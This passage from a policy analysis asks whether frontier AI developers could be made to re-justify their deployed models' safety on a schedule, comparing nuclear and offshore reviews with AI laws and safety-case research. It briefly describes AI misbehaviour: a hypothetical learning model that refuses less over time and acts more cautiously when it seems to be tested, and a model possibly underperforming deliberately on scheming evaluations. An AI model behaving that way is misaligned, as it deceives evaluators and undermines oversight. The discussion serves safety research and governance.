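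What the audit covers matters more than how often it happens. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as an audit of compliance with the act's framework requirements. An auditor can therefore find that a company assessed a model when its framework required it, without deciding whether the assessment was right. Such an audit would probably have caught QinetiQ signing off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports, but it would have been less useful at Oroville, where the required reviews did take place.

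New York's RAISE Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Skadden describes the Illinois act as generally following the California and New York regimes, so companies covered in New York will probably face similar duties on frameworks and reports. New York does not require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so the yearly checking is left to developers.

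### What companies promise

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities, and committed to publishing Risk Reports on its models. A recurring report can cover models that are already in use, whereas California requires a transparency report only when a company releases or substantially modifies a model.

The commitment binds Anthropic only as long as it keeps the policy, and the company can loosen its own rules. According to Semafor, the same rewrite dropped Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. SB 53 limits this freedom a little by requiring companies covered by the act to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks.

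In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. The case would be made while work was stopped, as it was at British reactors, which shut down every two years and could restart only when the regulator was satisfied. Much would depend on who judged the case, since a developer that approved its own would face only a deadline it had set itself. The proposal concerns models still in training, so it would not reopen the safety case for a model already on sale.

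### Procedures and models

The table compares these duties with the nuclear and offshore ones on the four choices that every regime has to make: what the standard is, who makes the case, when they make it, and what follows. It also shows what each duty reopens.

| Duty | What it reopens | Standard | Who argues and who checks | When | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic safety review of a nuclear plant | The case for one plant | Current standards, as far as reasonably practicable | Operator argues; regulator assesses | Every ten years | Agreed improvements, or closure |
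| US nuclear licence renewal | The ageing of one plant | The plant's own licensing basis | Operator argues; NRC decides | When the operator applies, usually for 20 more years | A renewed licence or none |
| Offshore thorough review | The case for one installation | Current standards, as far as reasonably practicable | Operator reviews; regulator gets a summary | At least every five years | Revised case; regulator can order more |
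| EU Code: Model Report update | The case for one model | The company's own risk criteria, with state-of-the-art tests | Company argues; AI Office gets the report | On a trigger, and every six months with exemptions | Company adds safeguards, or restricts or withdraws the model |
| EU Code: Framework assessment | The company's procedures | Whether they suit its models and staff follow them | Company | Every 12 months, or sooner | Updated Framework; plan to correct breaches |
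| Framework review in California and Illinois (New York probably similar) | The company's procedures | The company's own framework | Company | Every year | Published changes |
| California: internal-use summaries | Risks from models used inside the company | The company's own assessment | Company; state office gets a summary | Every three months, or on the company's own schedule | No approval needed |
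| Illinois audit | The company's compliance | The act's framework requirements | Independent auditor | Every year from 2028 | Published audit report |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Risks from the company's models | The company's own policy | Company | At intervals set by its policy | Company decides |
| OpenAI's proposal | One training run | A safety case | Developer argues | Before the run continues | The run waits for the case |

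The yearly duties mostly concern procedures. A company could review its framework on time and pass an Illinois audit while the justification for one of its models was out of date. Reviewing procedures is still useful, because one bad rule about when to retest can affect every model a company sells.

Among the official duties, only Measure 7.6 requires a company to revisit its safety justification for a particular model after release even if it has not modified the model. The measure is part of a voluntary code, and its requirement for scheduled updates covers only a company's most capable models. Once the model in the example has a better successor, it may drop out of that group even if millions of people still use it. A researcher might then find a new way to misuse it, but the company would have to send the AI Office an update only if it recognised that the discovery had undermined its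 justification.

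## Whether scheduled re-justification could work for deployed AI systems

The EU's six-month duty covers only the most capable models of companies that signed a voluntary code. A government could go further and require developers to argue again, at set dates, that each powerful model they keep in use is still safe enough. The argument for such a duty has five premises:

1. The risk from a deployed model, or what people know about that risk, changes after release.
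2. Reviews that only an event can set off miss some of these changes.
3. There is a standard for developers to argue against.
4. Developers can produce evidence that meets the standard.
5. When an argument fails, someone can act on the failure.

There is good evidence that the risk from deployed AI systems changes, and that reviews triggered by specific events miss some of the changes. Agreed safety standards, and evidence that would meet them, are much harder to find. Acting on a failed safety argument is easy if the model runs only on its developer's computers, but nearly impossible if anyone can download it.

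### Licences and living safety cases

Early proposals were for licences. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested that governments might license the most capable models, as they do other high-risk activities, if the danger to the public became severe enough. A licence could cover deployment, development or both. Licensing only deployment might come too late, because someone could steal or leak a model before its release. *Certified Safe* (2024) favoured approval regulation, under which a developer needs official approval for its model. It acknowledged that applicants might misreport their experiments. Chubu Electric did this with its simulated earthquakes.

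Expiring licences have been proposed in more detail for computer chips than for AI models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a cryptographic key that lets an AI chip do a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new key. This would enforce renewal without an inspector, and heavy users would have to renew more often than light ones. But the operator would have to argue that a model was safe only if the government made that a condition of the next key.

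Lawmakers in Europe and the American states have since chosen frameworks, reports and, in Illinois, audits. None of these requires a developer to renew its permission to offer a model. The closest current proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), would have independent auditors issue certificates that either expire on a set date or become invalid after a material change. Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings.

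Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, call the safety case a "living document" that a developer should keep updating after release, both periodically and in response to triggers such as a new jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards). They set no interval, although they give two years as an example of how long a case might stay valid. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds a pattern for keeping a case valid as the model and its tools change, in which the developer compares each new version with the last, dates the evidence and sets alert thresholds for the most important measures.

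Safety engineers reply that a safety case was always supposed to work this way. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise much of the work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment, when a developer argues that its model is safe because tests have found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that testing is only one part of the argument. They want the AI case to start before training and last until the model is retired. An early start also helps later reviews, since reviewers can reopen a decision only if somebody recorded it. If nobody wrote down why a developer left certain material in the training data, a review two years later can do little more than test the finished model again.

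### Fixed weights, changing risk

The claim that risk changes over time is hardest to defend for a model that stays the same. Developers normally fix a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, before release. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an evaluation of such a model remains valid until the next update. If so, reviewing an unchanged model would only repeat the original tests.

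The risk of a deployed AI system depends not only on the model's weights but also on its instructions, its filters, the tools and databases it can reach, its memory, and the limits on how much each customer can use it. A developer that relaxes a filter or adds a tool changes the risk without changing the weights, a problem that *Frontier AI Auditing* calls configuration drift. Outsiders may not even know whether the weights have changed, since companies disclose little about their updates.

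People also find better ways to draw out abilities a model already has. Suppose a model completes a dangerous hacking task in 10% of attempts when its developer tests it. A year later somebody writes a program that lets the model try ten times and checks which attempt worked. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case includes a margin for one year of expected gains from better prompts and supporting software. Once the gains exceed the margin, the developer has to write a new case.

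New users can change the risk too. Google DeepMind published a safety case for the "internal deployment" of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Outside reviewers could not tell whether the term covered a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs products such as Android and Gmail. The same model would pose very different risks in the two settings.

A better objection is that an old model becomes less dangerous as stronger ones appear, because a criminal would use the best model available. This is often true, but if the stronger models have stronger safeguards, the old one may become the easiest to misuse, and its developer will probably be giving it less attention by then.

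### Models that learn while in use

Some future models may update their weights as people use them, so their behavior could change without an attacker or a decision by the developer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, so it gets better at exploiting them. Users who push back when it refuses a request usually turn out to have good reasons, so it gradually refuses less. It may also start behaving more cautiously when a conversation looks like a test.

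Fixed review dates are a poor safeguard for such a model. Suppose it answers 1% of harmful requests at release, and that share grows by a tenth every week. By a six-month review, it would be answering about 12%. A developer that measured the share weekly and had to stop and reassess once it doubled would do so in the eighth week. This rule is a drift bound, the Oxford post's term for a limit on how far a model may move from the version that evaluators tested.

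Frequent testing has its own difficulty, because a model that learns from its conversations may also learn from the tests. The post suggests checking whether the mechanisms that produce the model's refusals are still intact, but says researchers don't yet have reliable tools for this. According to the post, learning of this kind had not reached frontier models at scale as of January 2026. For now, the case for a schedule is based on models with fixed weights.

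### What triggers miss

AI developers can log requests and run automated tests every night, so they can watch their models much more closely than a nuclear operator can watch for rare floods. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, finds a pattern of "continuous recertification" in safety-critical fields, in which the safety argument changes along with the system. In one automotive example, the safety case relies partly on a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs. If monitoring works well enough, a scheduled review seems redundant.

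The automotive example is hard to apply to general-purpose models. An automotive system has a limited job, so engineers can say which inputs are unfamiliar, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Monitoring also covers only what someone chose to measure, and much of the harm from misuse happens where the developer cannot see it.

Developers would also have to agree on how much change should trigger a review, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* there is no consensus on this. Whatever threshold they chose, small changes could add up without triggering a review, like the small rises in the coastal plant's flood estimate, unless the developer compared each result with the last full assessment.

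A list of triggers can go out of date because it contains only the dangers its writers thought of. At a scheduled review, someone has to check whether the list is still complete. This takes less work than repeating every test, and it makes scheduled reviews useful even where monitoring is good.

### Is there a standard?

Nuclear reviewers can compare an old plant with the rules for new ones, but no comparable set of rules exists for frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers in other industries derive their safety requirements from established regulations and standards, which AI developers cannot yet do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus and lists choosing risk criteria and deciding whether a risk is acceptable among the unsolved problems.

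Even the definition of the harm to be prevented varies. California's law counts an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Google DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers of its case defined it as 100 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or losses above $1 billion. An influential 2024 framework for AI safety cases by Clymer and colleagues refers to thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. An accident that killed 80 people and did little other damage would meet only the first definition.

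Feakins and colleagues suggest the British test of what is reasonably practicable, but applying it requires a rough estimate of the risk. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. If that chance is one in 100,000 a year, the safeguard saves an average of $5 million a year, a twentieth of its cost, and a developer could argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate. If the chance is one in 10,000, the saving is $50 million and the argument fails. Experts on AI disagree about that chance by far more than a factor of ten. Treating the harm as infinite doesn't help, because then no safeguard would ever cost too much.

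But reviews can start without an agreed standard. A developer that claimed at release that its filter stopped 99% of dangerous requests, and now finds that it stops 60%, has failed by its own measure. Holding developers to their original claims resembles American licence renewal and has the same weakness, since a lax claim is easy to meet. Britain's Magnox reviews also found problems without applying modern standards to the stations. Buhl and colleagues expect developers to learn what good safety cases look like by writing them, but warn decision-makers against relying on such cases before the methods improve.

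### Can developers produce the evidence?

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes the objective that the system's yearly chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths be below one in ten million. Showing this from experience alone would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event, so developers have to argue indirectly. So far they mostly argue that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

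In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested one such argument. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. A model would need to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans and be sufficiently aware of its own situation to do this, and tests suggested that Gemini fell short.

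The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, a method they took from Leveson to counter confirmation bias. They first attacked the claim that severe harm requires great skill at hiding. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases the people involved had access to an important system and the ordinary checks failed, without anyone hiding anything.

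The reviewers found that the test results gave moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on Google DeepMind's own tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. The tests were narrow, and the company had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. The reviewers also praised the case as unusually explicit, and they could criticise it in such detail only because the company had published it.

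Barrett and colleagues found a problem with how long the case would last. The company assumed that if a model stayed below a warning threshold, no model it developed before the next regular test would reach the more dangerous level of ability that the threshold is meant to warn of. But some of the abilities that could undermine the case, such as a model's awareness of its situation, also make the model more useful, so the company has reason to improve them, whereas the operator of a coastal plant gains nothing from a higher sea level. Barrett and colleagues therefore wanted the company to state in the case how long it would remain valid and what behaviour would invalidate it.

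Buhl and colleagues expect that, as models improve, developers will no longer be able to argue that a model is safe because it is incapable of serious harm. Developers would then have to argue that their safeguards hold or that the model can be trusted, and in 2024 no established methods could support either claim. Buhl and colleagues say a developer that cannot make an adequate case for such a model should not deploy it. On this view, a lack of evidence is a valid finding of the review and no reason to abandon it. That is right in principle, but if every honest case failed, governments would come under great pressure to accept weaker ones.

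Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that writing safety cases has bad effects on how developers think, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They blame the problem on cases that merely confirm a decision, which engineers call "paper safety". But they don't show that a deadline will produce proper cases. For decades, British offshore operators have been legally required to review their safety cases, and critics still complain of long documents that few people read.

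Buhl and colleagues propose giving the regulator a second document, a "risk case" in which outsiders attack the developer's argument. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, which their inventors had meant as a replacement for safety cases. That objection concerns the history of risk cases more than their usefulness. Barrett and colleagues wrote three counter-cases against Google DeepMind's argument, which helped them find weaknesses that the original had left out.

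### Acting on a failed argument

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restore a filter, remove a tool, restrict access or withdraw the model, in some cases within hours. Repairs to a nuclear plant can take years. But withdrawing a model would hurt businesses that had built products on it, so a developer or regulator would usually try restrictions first.

Some copies of a model are harder to reach. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers sometimes transfer custom weights to a data centre the customer controls, and that thieves could run stolen weights without any of the developer's safeguards. A contract can require a customer to install an update or delete the weights, but nothing comparable binds someone who stole them.

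Scheduled re-justification assumes that a system can be withdrawn if it fails a review, and this assumption fails most clearly for openly released weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, run them without filters and train them further. If a review finds a year later that the model is too dangerous, the developer can take down its own copy and ask hosting sites to do the same, but it cannot recall the copies that people already have. The review could still be useful if it stopped the release of a successor, helped software companies decide which flaws to fix first, or led hospitals and banks to strengthen their defences.

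The argument for an open release therefore has to be much stronger at the start. A margin for one year of improvements may be enough for a hosted model, because its developer can reopen the case when the year ends. An open model needs a margin for every tool and training method that people will use on it while copies exist. No developer can estimate that margin with much confidence, so the developer would have to show either that the model is far from having dangerous abilities or that the harm would be tolerable even without any safeguards.

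### How often?

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete by how long the task would take a skilled person. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time at 4.2 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put it at roughly four. If task length doubled every four months, it would double 30 times in the ten years between nuclear safety reviews, growing from 12 hours to about six million working years. That figure is absurd, and is useful only for showing that nobody can plan that far ahead. Over six months, task length would double 1.5 times, growing from 12 hours to 34.

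The latest estimates of how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is growing disagree. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports growth from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a doubling every 4.7 months. But METR's range for the newer model runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could be anywhere from 3.5 to 5.6 months. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter tasks in real work and much slower growth between June and October than the METR trend implies.

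In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On the central estimate, the models improve as much in six months as they previously did in a year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

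The choice between review intervals of six months and ten years doesn't depend on the exact doubling time. Even if tasks doubled only once a year, there would be ten doublings in ten years, a thousandfold increase, and half a doubling in six months. The choice between three months and a year depends much more on the estimate.

These trends describe successive models, and a model with fixed weights doesn't follow them. They show how soon a developer will need arguments for its next models and how quickly the tools around an old model may improve, but not how quickly the old model's own risk grows.

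A model may also be obsolete before its review is due. On METR's measure, GPT-5.2 led for about two months before Claude Opus 4.6 overtook it. Barrett and colleagues took three months to complete one round of review. If reviews began every six months, lasted three months and led to repairs within another month, the average time between a new finding and the repairs would be seven months by the delay formula.

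A model may stay on sale for years after newer ones overtake it, with fewer people watching it. A rule could require developers to either retire a model or justify it again after a set period. Models retired before then would never need a review, and developers would have a reason to withdraw old ones that few customers still needed. The rule would do little for open-weight models, since developers cannot retire them once the weights are released.

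### What should the developer justify?

A nuclear review has an obvious subject, the plant on its site. An AI developer may have dozens of related models in use, some sharing the same filters. A regulator could require a safety case for each model, for a family of models, for the safeguards, or for the developer as a whole.

| Subject of the review | What it would probably catch | What it could miss |
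|---|---|---|
| One model | New ways of drawing out its abilities | A riskier model elsewhere in the company |
| A family of models | Weaknesses that the versions share | A customer's version with fewer restrictions |
| The safeguards | A jailbreak that works on several models | What the models can do without safeguards |
| The developer | Poor security, unsafe decisions, undisclosed models | An outdated argument for a particular model |

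*Frontier AI Auditing* argues for reviewing the developer as a whole rather than each model separately. An auditor can be right about a well-controlled flagship model and still mislead the public if the company also runs a riskier model with broader access internally. Safe parts can combine into an unsafe system, and strong protection for customers' accounts does little good if thieves can copy the model's weights. The paper recommends a thorough review of slow-changing matters such as management and security once or twice a year, extra reviews after events such as new releases, and automated monitoring of the models' behaviour.

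A review of a whole company risks becoming a review of its procedures, since those are easiest to examine. The yearly checks in American state laws already tend to do this. A regulator could guard against this by requiring the developer to list every model in use and point to a current safety argument for each.

Reviewing every model separately would take a lot of labour. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on one round of review, with little help from the developer. If ten developers each had to justify five models twice a year, and each justification took one such round, the reviews would take 400 person-months a year, or about 33 people working full time. If each developer instead made one case for a family of models, the reviews would take about seven people. France saves work in a similar way with its series of reactors.

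A family case would cover the shared training methods, abilities and safeguards, and a short supplement for each model would cover its tools, customers and differences from the rest of the family. Feakins and colleagues warn against splitting a safety case into parts, such as one for early training, because decisions at different stages affect one another. Somebody would therefore have to judge the family case and its supplements together, as in the IAEA's global assessment of a plant. Each supplement should compare its model with both its predecessor and the last version that reviewers examined in full.
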